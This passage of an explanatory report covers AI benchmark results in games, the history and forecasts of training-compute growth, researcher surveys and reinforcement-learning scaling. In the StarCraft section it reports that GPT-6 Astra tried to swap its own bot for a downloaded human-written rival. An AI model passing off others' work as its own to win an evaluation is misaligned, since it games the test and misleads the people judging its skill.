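| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, more thinking mostly improves the score, apart from an odd dip at low effort. With the Provider Adapter, it makes almost no difference. Keeping the model's reasoning raised the score more than any amount of additional thinking did, and it was cheaper, at $18,817 for the 99.9% run versus $26,098 for the 62.7% run. In the standard harness, the model must have spent much of its thinking repeating reasoning it had already done.

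*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, published by TNW, criticises news reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. That is still an eightfold increase in about two months. The standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter is closer to how people use them. Both are fair tests of skill at unfamiliar games, because neither harness contains help written for these games.

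Models from three companies have now scored above 97%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026, followed in November by Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00%. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, so these scores are comparable with Astra's 62.7% only if they come from the standard one.

Other new models still do very badly. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% and Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.42%, although they scored 94.5% and 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles in which the player works out a rule from a few examples. Several low scorers are the smaller versions in their families, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82%. That would fit the idea that more training compute makes models better at handling new games, but the models also differ in training data and methods, so the scores alone can't show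 this.

### How much of the skill is the model's own?

Other developers have changed the harness more than OpenAI did. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 13.3% on the public games with the standard harness, reached 85.1% with NVIDIA's software. The software has the model write its understanding of a game as a working program, test it and save it for later levels. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This comparison means little unless both scores come from the same games, because the public ones are easier.

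The ARC Prize Foundation does not accept such results as evidence of general ability, because a harness can contain its designers' knowledge of the games. In an early test on a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% both ways. The foundation also published a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying the moves of human players. The human contribution may only have moved to the harness, similar to the shift Brooks described in image recognition.

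Researchers also disagree about why models failed at first. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that the main obstacle was perception rather than planning, since a model has to recognise objects in thousands of numbers. *DiG-bench* (2026) gives this some support. When its researchers rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, people no longer needed fewer steps than the models. But some puzzles are spatial and could not be translated exactly, so the rewritten games may have been easier for a language model. The foundation thinks perception was not the limit, because the right harness let the same model solve a game in the same text format. This does not fully settle the question, since code in a harness can find the objects for the model.

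With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra also took fewer actions than people on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. It kept very compact notes. In one game, it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record its position, that it was carrying nothing and the direction it faced. When ARC Prize let it run code in a separate test, it wrote a program to find routes through the maze game, then added others for fighting guards and predicting patrols. It also compared its predictions with what happened.

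Unlike DQN, Astra needed less experience of a new game than people did, but only after training on an enormous amount of other material. Its computing during play was also expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. By comparison, the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

Training on similar games could explain part of the result. ARC Prize suspects that this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour numbering in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned it. A company could produce thousands of games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them, which would make new games in that style more familiar to the model. The private games reduce this risk but do not remove it. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation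 but does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. It points out that every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect.

### Real-time strategy, at one remove

Language models have been much weaker than specialist agents at StarCraft, which, unlike ARC-AGI-3, keeps running while the model chooses a move. In an early experiment with a version of StarCraft II that describes the game in text, language models with additional training played about as well as Gold-level players, far below AlphaStar's Grandmaster level.

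StarSkirmish, a competition run by Kai McPheeters, avoids the problem of speed by giving each model an hour to program a bot that can play as the Protoss, one of StarCraft's three races. The bots then fight each other. This tests programming and knowledge of strategy more than the model's own play. It also uses compute very differently from AlphaStar, which practiced for weeks.

In a match on 2 October 2026, Astra faced Claude Opus 5.5 and Pluto, a human-made bot. Kicevski (2026) summarises the games site Kotaku's account of the match in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival*. While struggling, Astra downloaded Stardust, which McPheeters describes as the top-rated StarCraft bot written by a person, and tried to use it instead of its own bot. McPheeters restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue. One match is not enough to rank the models, but if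 McPheeters had not noticed the substitution, the competition would have credited Astra with skill that a human programmer had built into Stardust.

A match in League of Legends, a team game similar to Dota 2, would test a general-purpose model directly. In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed one between Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, and T1, the reigning world champions. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* reports that Grok would watch a monitor through a camera, with eyesight no sharper than normal human vision, and would react and click no faster than a professional player. Unlike Grok, OpenAI Five never had to read a screen. T1 replied that it was ready, and its star player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said he believed the team could win. The match had no date as of April 2026, and there appear to be no later reports that it has taken place.

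## Has training compute grown as forecast?

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the predecessor of the model that Musk wants to pit against T1, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about 7,500 times as much as OpenAI Five. But if the largest training runs had kept growing as fast as they did between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, a run in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, would have used roughly 50,000 times as much compute as Grok 4 did.

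### Elevenfold growth every year

The fast trend comes from *AI and Compute*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote for OpenAI in May 2018. They chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to estimate it. They counted each addition or multiplication as one operation, whatever the precision of the numbers. AlexNet trained for 5.5 days on two GPUs, each rated at 0.00158 petaflop/s and running at a third of that speed, which comes to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

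The line that best fits their data doubles every 3.43 months, according to the chart's caption, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) reproduces. To convert a doubling time of d months into yearly growth, one calculates

growth per year = 2^(12/d)

which gives about 11.5 for 3.4 months. The 300,000-fold rise from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero took only about five years. Had compute doubled every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law, it would have grown about 12-fold.

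OpenAI later added results from before 2012, starting with the 1959 perceptron, an early neural network. Compute in these older results doubled about every two years, close to Moore's law. The periods when funding and interest in AI collapsed hardly show in the data.

Amodei and Hernandez attributed the faster growth after 2012 partly to better chips, but mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100.

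They also wrote that cost would eventually limit the number of chips, and physics would limit the efficiency of each chip. But the largest runs used hardware that cost only millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. They thought the trend could last several more years, though they warned that past growth could not show how long. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, was more confident. He told a US House committee in 2018, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years".

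### Who could pay for it?

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated when such growth would become unaffordable. Compute was growing tenfold about every year, while its price fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, it would reach two possible limits:

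- $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on research and development in a year, after 3.7 to 4.6 years.
- $200 billion, or 1% of US economic output, after 4.9 to 6 years. The United States had spent about this share on the Manhattan Project at its peak.

New hardware that made computing 1,000 times cheaper would add another three to four years. Carey therefore expected the trend to end within 3.5 to 10 years. The calculation mistakenly uses 0.97 tenfold increases per year instead of 0.97 years per tenfold increase, so both ends of that range are a few months too late.

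Carey also compared the trend with the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. The median estimate was about 7 million petaflop/s-days, which the trend would have reached by early 2022. Grok 4's training run came close in 2025, at 5.8 million. But the estimates range from 200 to 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days, so a run of this size is weak evidence that a machine has the resources to match a person.

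Many people had taken OpenAI's chart as a sign that very capable AI would arrive sooner than expected, but Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, pointed out that it could equally support the opposite view. The chart showed that researchers had used far more compute than people had realised to achieve AI's progress so far, so each additional unit of compute must have contributed less. Faster growth was also harder to sustain, so progress might soon slow. Garfinkel noted that people usually take rapidly rising research costs as a bad sign, as in drug development, where spending has grown exponentially without speeding up the discovery of new drugs.

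*On AI and Compute*, a reply from March 2019, accepts that the trend would soon end but questions the rest of Garfinkel's argument, which requires a fairly exact idea of how capable AI systems already are. If people had underestimated those systems, the additional compute might have produced more progress than they thought. Data on training compute cannot settle this disagreement, but they can be used to test the prediction that such rapid growth would not last.

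### What later counts found

Growth slowed soon after OpenAI published its analysis. Alex Lyzhov noticed the slowdown in 2021, according to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, while OpenAI's trend predicted more than 500 times as much.

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 notable AI systems from 1952 to 2022. They found that training compute doubled every 3.7 months between AlexNet and AlphaZero, which is close to OpenAI's figure. They differ from OpenAI mainly in how they explain this growth. In their preferred explanation, a few companies began spending much more than everyone else in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo. Fitting a single line through modest early projects and expensive later ones makes this jump in spending look like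 steady, rapid growth.

When the two groups are separated, the doubling time is about six months for ordinary projects and ten months for the largest. Sevilla and colleagues are not confident that the groups are distinct, and they warn that the slower growth among the largest projects could be noise. They found no consistent trend for games alone. The estimated doubling time for their 13 game-playing systems is 4.5 months, but the margin of error is so wide that compute for games might have been shrinking.

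| Count | Systems and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | large training runs, 2012 to 2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | notable systems, 1952 to 2010 | 21 months | 1.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | ordinary projects, 2010 to 2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | largest projects, late 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
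| Epoch AI | notable models, 2010 to 2025 | 5.6 months | 4.4-fold |
| Epoch AI | leading language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, which gives a range of four- to sixfold. Training compute has therefore kept growing much faster than Moore's law, though at less than half the yearly rate that OpenAI found.

### Extending the 2018 trend to 2025

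OpenAI's figures put AlphaGo Zero at 0.0058 × 300,000 = 1,740 petaflop/s-days, or about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Grok 4 appeared 93 months later, in July 2025. With one doubling every 3.4 months:

1. 93 / 3.4 = 27.35 doublings
2. 2^27.35 = about 1.7 × 10^8
3. 1.5 × 10^23 × 1.7 × 10^8 = about 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of training compute was 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4. The extrapolation is therefore too high by a factor of about 50,000.

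Amodei and Hernandez did not claim that the trend would last until 2025. Brockman's forecast ran to the middle of 2023, when the trend would have reached about 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP. The largest model with a published estimate at that point was GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so his forecast was too high by a factor of about 9,000.

If the starting estimate were off by a factor of two or three, the accuracy OpenAI aimed for, the result for 2025 would still be at least 17,000 times too high. But Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 230 times less than OpenAI's figure, probably because it leaves out the practice games. In the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, choosing moves for those games took more than a trillion passes through the network, while adjusting the network took the equivalent of about 4 billion. Including the games would multiply the total by about 280, close to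 the gap between the two estimates.

The new estimate also changes the growth rate, because AlphaGo Zero was the end point of the 300,000-fold rise. The table compares several versions of the test. One starts from Google's translation system GNMT, the largest model in Epoch AI's list through the end of 2017.

| Starting point | Starting compute | Doubling time | Result for July 2025 | Compared with Grok 4 |
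|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI's estimate | 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.4 months | 2.6 × 10^31 | 50,000 times too high |
| AlphaGo Zero, Epoch AI's estimate | 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP | 3.4 months | 1.1 × 10^29 | 220 times too high |
| The same, with growth recalculated from AlexNet | 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP | 5.8 months | 4 × 10^25 | 12 times too low |
| GNMT, with growth recalculated from AlexNet | 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 3.5 months | 8.6 × 10^30 | 17,000 times too high |

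The third row is a poor test of OpenAI's trend because, on Epoch AI's figures, AlphaGo Zero was not the largest training run of its time. GNMT is a better starting point because OpenAI and Epoch AI agree on its compute to within a few per cent. Starting from GNMT gives nearly the same doubling time as OpenAI's chart and a similar overshoot. The fast growth up to 2016 was therefore real, and the forecast failed because that growth did not continue.

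Forecasts based on more data have done better. In May 2024, Epoch AI recommended four- to fivefold a year as a baseline for future growth. The largest model then in its list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, released in December 2023, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Growth at that rate gives 4.5 to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025, and the estimate for Grok 4 falls within this range. This is only one result over a short period, and Epoch AI made both the forecast and the estimate. Sevilla and colleagues found a ten-month doubling time for the largest projects. Starting from Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest language models of 2021, that rate gives only about 1/26 of the compute estimated for Grok 4.

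### Why the fast growth ended

Much of the growth up to 2017 came from a jump from a few chips to thousands, which researchers could not repeat. AlexNet trained on two GPUs, and five years later AlphaZero used about 5,000 chips, or about 2,500 times as many. Epoch AI reports that a Google project used 800 GPUs in 2016 and that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 in 2024, an increase of only about 20-fold in eight years.

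Carey was right that the trend would end, but the largest runs cost far less than his spending limits. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3, so some of the best-known runs after 2017 cost less than AlphaGo Zero. Large companies could have paid for bigger runs but chose not to. Sevilla and colleagues also mention the global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 and the difficulty of dividing a model among thousands of chips. Some companies may also have kept their largest models secret.

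Cost would eventually have become an obstacle. On the 2018 trend, a training run in July 2025 would have used 1.7 × 10^8 times AlphaGo Zero's compute. Even if the price of computing had fallen tenfold every four years, the faster of Carey's two rates, that run would have cost about $20 trillion.

Actual costs rose more slowly. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models, including energy and the price of hardware spread over its useful life, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI's more recent figure for training costs is 3.5-fold a year. This fits its other estimates. If compute grows fivefold a year and chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar, costs grow 5 / 1.49 = 3.4-fold. Compute growth at the 2018 rate would have required costs to rise nearly eightfold a year.

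### From games to language models

The largest training runs also moved from games to language. In Epoch AI's earlier count, which used the higher estimates for the AlphaGo programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first models to pass 10^23 FLOP, two years before any language model. On the newer figures, AlphaStar passed this mark in October 2019, three months before Meena, a Google chatbot. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

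Epoch AI counted no game-playing models after 2021 that were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. DeepNash, the Stratego program, probably belongs in that group, since estimates based on its hardware put its training compute at two to three times that amount. But even DeepNash used only about a hundredth of the compute that GPT-4 used a year later.

The move to language probably helped keep training compute growing. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar brought DeepMind publicity, but OpenAI could sell access to GPT-3. A company that expects customers to pay for a better model has a reason to finance a larger run. A single chart of the largest runs therefore combines game-playing research with commercial language models such as Grok 4, which were funded for different reasons.

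### How long can fivefold growth last?

A company that wants a larger training run can use more chips, faster chips or more time. In Epoch AI's analysis, using more chips accounts for 40% to 48% of the growth in training compute, depending on how many of the top models the analysis includes. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018.

Training runs cannot keep getting longer for many more years. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a competitor that starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. The largest runs should reach nine months around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. If nothing else changed, training compute would then grow about 3- to 3.5-fold a year instead of 5-fold.

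Companies could make up the difference with more chips, but the chips need power and buildings. The largest AI data centres draw nearly a gigawatt, enough for about a million US homes, and take about two years to build. In that time, compute that grows fivefold a year rises 25-fold. At the 2018 rate, it would rise more than 130-fold.

The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million H100 GPUs. At a third of its rated speed, it could deliver about 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP in nine months, or 23 times the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would need that much by the middle of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should have about 2.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028, which would support the trend for only about seven more months. Developers can also spread a run across several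 data centres, but they need many of the same chips for experiments and for serving customers.

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, its share of the new supply doubles every year, which is possible only while that share is small. Epoch AI notes that leading developers have grown by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, and that others still own many chips. Once the leaders control most of the supply, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Investment in AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so production would be hard to speed up much further.

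Epoch AI nevertheless expects current trends to continue through 2030, and spending gives this some support. Its *Publications* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Over a full year, that rate would be nearly twice Carey's $20 billion limit for a single private experiment, although it covers all of Anthropic's computing.

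### Models without published estimates

It is harder to say whether the largest runs of 2026 have kept up with fivefold growth, because Epoch AI's list ends in September 2025 and there are no public estimates for closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4 as the largest known run. It had projected that about 30 notable models would pass 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but its list contains only three that have: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4.

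When a developer reveals little about a model, researchers can estimate its training compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose training compute they know. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that these estimates are unsuitable for studying how compute affects performance, because they are based on performance. For its most speculative estimates, Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction.

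An error that large, in either direction, would equal about two years of fivefold annual growth, but it would not make the 2018 trend correct. If Grok 4 had used 31 times more compute than Epoch AI estimates, the extrapolation would still be about 1,700 times too high. An undisclosed training run could not explain the gap either, since 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP would require more than 2,000 data centres the size of Colossus 2 running for nine months.

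## Can progress in games forecast other abilities?

Even if training compute had grown as fast as OpenAI's 2018 trend, the trend would not have told anyone what the extra compute could do. To get from Dota 2 to other kinds of work, the argument for scaling needs four steps:

1. The compute used for training keeps growing.
2. Skill at a given task rises with compute.
3. With more compute, harder tasks come within reach one after another.
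4. Tasks outside games follow the same pattern.

If each of the argument's four steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole argument is about 41% likely to hold (0.8⁴).

The growth of compute has the best evidence, and the main doubt is how long companies can keep finding the money, chips and electricity.

For skill at a given task, the best evidence comes from scaling experiments like those in Hex and Craftax, though Zheng and colleagues tested only one learning algorithm. AI researchers also credit inputs other than compute for progress. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked them how much less progress the field would have made over the previous decade with half as much of any one of five inputs. Respondents rated the falling price of computing as the most important, but thought that data, funding, algorithms and researchers'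 effort had all contributed substantially. Many answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

The claim about harder tasks relies on the sequence from backgammon to Dota 2. People picked these landmarks after the programs had succeeded, and researchers changed their methods along the way. Predicting which tasks AI will master next would be a fairer test. Extending the claim to tasks outside games has the least support, because results from games are not direct evidence about other tasks.

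### What researchers expected in 2016

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, collected forecasts from 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, a few months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. They asked when AI would be able to reach 32 milestones, and asked at least 24 people about each one. Respondents gave either the years by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, or the chance that it would be reached by each of three given years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and reported when the average reached 50%.

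| Milestone | 50% date in the 2016 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | still unmet in January 2022 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | about 2020 | Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice | about 2023 | in 2021 EfficientZero came close to DQN's level with two hours of practice |
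| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | about 2025 | Agent57 beat the human benchmark in 2020 |
| Beat the best Go players with no more practice games than they have played | about 2034 | AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games in 2017 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counts only the poker and Atari milestones as met by January 2022. Both judgments are open to dispute. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top players but did not win the World Series of Poker. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human scores on the 57 Atari games that researchers normally use, but the milestone refers to all Atari games. If we accept Agent57, the Atari milestone was met about five years early.

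Zhang and colleagues leave out StarCraft. AlphaStar never showed that it could beat the best players, and the later surveys also require a program to play from a video of the screen, which AlphaStar did not do. If AlphaStar is accepted anyway, this milestone came more than two years early. Grace and colleagues suggest that Lee Sedol had probably played about 50,000 games of Go in his life. The three-day version of AlphaGo Zero used almost 100 times as many.

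If the forecasts were good, about half of the milestones should be met before the dates by which researchers gave them a 50% chance. The 2016 answers together implied that about four milestones would be met by January 2022. Two were, which is within the margin of error, so Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the surveyed researchers had been too cautious overall. But the surveyed researchers misjudged the order. They expected the Angry Birds milestone to be met first, and it was still unmet after those for poker and Atari had been met. It may have been feasible by then, though, and the 2016 question was only whether a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to.

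The two milestones that limit practice, in Atari and Go, were also not reached early, while programs with unlimited practice did better than expected. A handful of games is not much evidence, but we would expect this pattern if plentiful simulated experience was behind most of these successes.

The forecasts are unreliable. When Zhang and colleagues combined the same 2016 answers differently, the predicted date for Atari moved from about 2025 to late 2033. Researchers surveyed in autumn 2019, about half a year before Agent57 appeared, still predicted 2024.

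Success in games also had little effect on expectations about AI in general. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. In 2022, after OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Agent57, the date was 2060. A year later, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, it was 2047. This date depends heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, the estimated wait was 17 years when Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which the probability would reach a given level, and 34 years when they asked for the probability by a given year.

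### What the OpenAI Five hypothesis requires

Berner and colleagues made a bolder forecast. They hypothesized that the same methods can solve any zero-sum contest between two teams, given enough simulated copies. In a zero-sum contest, one side's gain is the other's loss.

Later results support this only in part. Tencent's agents for Honor of Kings fell short until they learned in stages, AlphaStar depended on data from human games, and DeepNash needed a modified reward for Stratego. Berner and colleagues could reply that their methods would have worked in all three games with enough compute, but nobody has tested this.

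Without a limit on compute, no failure could count against the hypothesis. A testable version would specify a new game and a compute limit, such as 1,000 petaflop/s-days, and rule out human data. It would also have to define "solve". KataGo can beat any professional but loses to a simple trick, so the definition should probably require beating opponents who have had weeks to look for weaknesses.

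The hypothesis does clarify which conditions helped OpenAI Five, starting with a fast simulator. OpenAI Five collected 45,000 years of play in 180 days of training, about 91,000 times as fast as a single game at normal speed. OpenAI acknowledged that needing so much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment".

The program also needs a clear score. Dota 2 always ends with a winner, so the researchers could design extra rewards for gold and towers and then check whether the agent won more often. Without such a check, training may produce an agent that is only good at collecting the rewards.

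Failure must also have minor consequences. An agent that starts with random parameters loses constantly, but in a simulator each loss uses only a little electricity.

Zero-sum games also have the advantage that self-play always supplies an opponent of about the agent's own strength. Most work outside games has no equivalent, so someone has to find tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the agent.

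| Task | Fast simulator | Clear score | Cheap failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Maths problems with known answers | not needed, since a computer can check an answer at once | yes | yes |
| Code that must pass tests | yes, a computer can run it | mostly, though tests miss some errors | yes, on an isolated computer |
| Folding laundry with a robot | partly, because cloth is hard to simulate | fairly clear | partly, because robots are slow and break |
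| Running a company for a year | no | no | no |

Maths fits best. A model can try the same problem thousands of times, and a wrong answer harms nobody.

Running a company meets none of these conditions. Even if a program could learn the job from only 10,000 attempts, far fewer than AlphaGo Zero needed for Go, it would need 10,000 real companies and would learn each result only after a year. The score would still be unclear, because a good profit may come from luck or from cutting maintenance that the company will need later. A simulated company would be faster, but the program would learn to exploit the simulation's errors.

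AI may still learn to run companies. A general-purpose model could learn much of the job from text and from shorter tasks with clear results. Whether that is enough depends on how well the model's skills transfer, and OpenAI Five provides no evidence about such transfer.

These conditions fit events since 2016 better than the researchers' sense of difficulty did. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave an even chance that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by early 2022. They gave the same odds that a program would match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university maths competition, only by about 2050. In 2023, respondents still expected robots to need some of the following ten years to reach the laundry milestone. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set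 of very difficult maths problems with answers that a computer can check.

### Training language models on maths and code

Much of language models' recent progress in maths comes from reinforcement learning, which companies now apply after the models have learned from text. In the standard procedure in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a model writes 16 solutions to the same maths problem. A program marks each one right (1) or wrong (0), then subtracts the average mark from each. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so a right solution gets 0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. Training then makes the right solutions more likely and the wrong ones less likely, much as PPO did with moves in Dota 2.

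If all 16 solutions to a problem are right or all are wrong, every solution gets zero and the model learns nothing from them. A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, unlike an opponent in self-play, which improves with the model. Khatri and colleagues got better results when they permanently dropped any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

They measured the share of solutions that were right on 1,000 problems kept out of training. It followed an S-shaped curve:

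R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the share at the start, A the ceiling, C the compute used, M the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. A hypothetical model that starts at 20%, with a ceiling of 60% and B = 1, reaches 40% when C equals M. Ten times as much compute adds 16 points, bringing it to about 56%, and another tenfold increase adds only 3, bringing it to just under 60%.

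These models' scores levelled off well below 100%. The best method had a ceiling of about 61%, and some popular methods had lower ones. In one test, calculating the model's final output with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer solutions slowed learning at first but also raised the ceiling. A larger model did much better, passing a smaller model's final score with a sixth of the training compute. Because the ceiling depends on the model and method, it isn't a limit of reinforcement learning in general.

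To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run and closely predicted the rest, up to 100,000. But this test only doubled the compute within one run, which is easier than predicting across Zheng and colleagues' hundredfold increase.

Khatri and colleagues warn that a method that looks better with little compute can fall behind with more. They measured performance on maths and code, mostly using problems drawn from the same collection as the training problems. They left tasks that require a model to act over many steps, which most resemble a job, to future work.

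### How much does another factor of ten buy?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that reinforcement learning is running out of gains that take little compute. He compares two graphs that OpenAI released with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show results on the AIME, a maths competition for US school students. When o1 used 100 times more compute to think about each problem, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%.

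The second line is about half as steep on a logarithmic scale, so the same improvement takes twice as many factors of ten. To match the gain from 100 times more thinking, a company would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Data from o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, are roughly consistent with this, with a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total compute used for training because companies had done so little of it before. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as training on text, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. If it uses as much compute as training on text, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10) / 2 = 5.5. Ord thinks xAI had reached this point with Grok 4 and that other companies were not far behind.

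Ord also estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning. This figure assumes that 100 times more training on text helps as much as 1,000 times more thinking, for which he cites Jones's study of the board game Hex and an estimate by Epoch AI. In Hex, however, ten times more training helped about as much as 15 times more search, so 100 times more training would help about as much as 225 times more search. Using that number reduces Ord's estimate from a million to about 50,000. That much reinforcement learning would still be unaffordable, but the difference shows how rough the estimate is.

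The preprint version of Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* concludes that most further gains will have to come from longer thinking. Companies pay for this thinking every time someone uses the model, but they pay for training only once.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer thinking, but disputes how long the cost of that thinking will matter. At the end of 2025, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath cost roughly a third of what it had eight months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold per year. It acknowledges that this may be too optimistic, because small, cheap models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

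Epoch AI also considers Ord's 10,000-fold figure weak evidence. OpenAI removed the compute figures from its graphs, which contain few points, and better methods can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, the best method improved more than twice as fast as a common older one. If the line in Ord's comparison became twice as steep, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold. Those tests used much less compute than o1 or o3, so they show that the slope can change but not whether it has changed in the largest models. Ord is more convincing about the cost of the next tenfold increase in compute, which follows from simple arithmetic, than about how much that increase will improve performance.

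### Measuring other abilities directly

We can directly measure how well models do other work instead of extrapolating from games. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026.

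METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it is hard to tell whether the trend has continued since.

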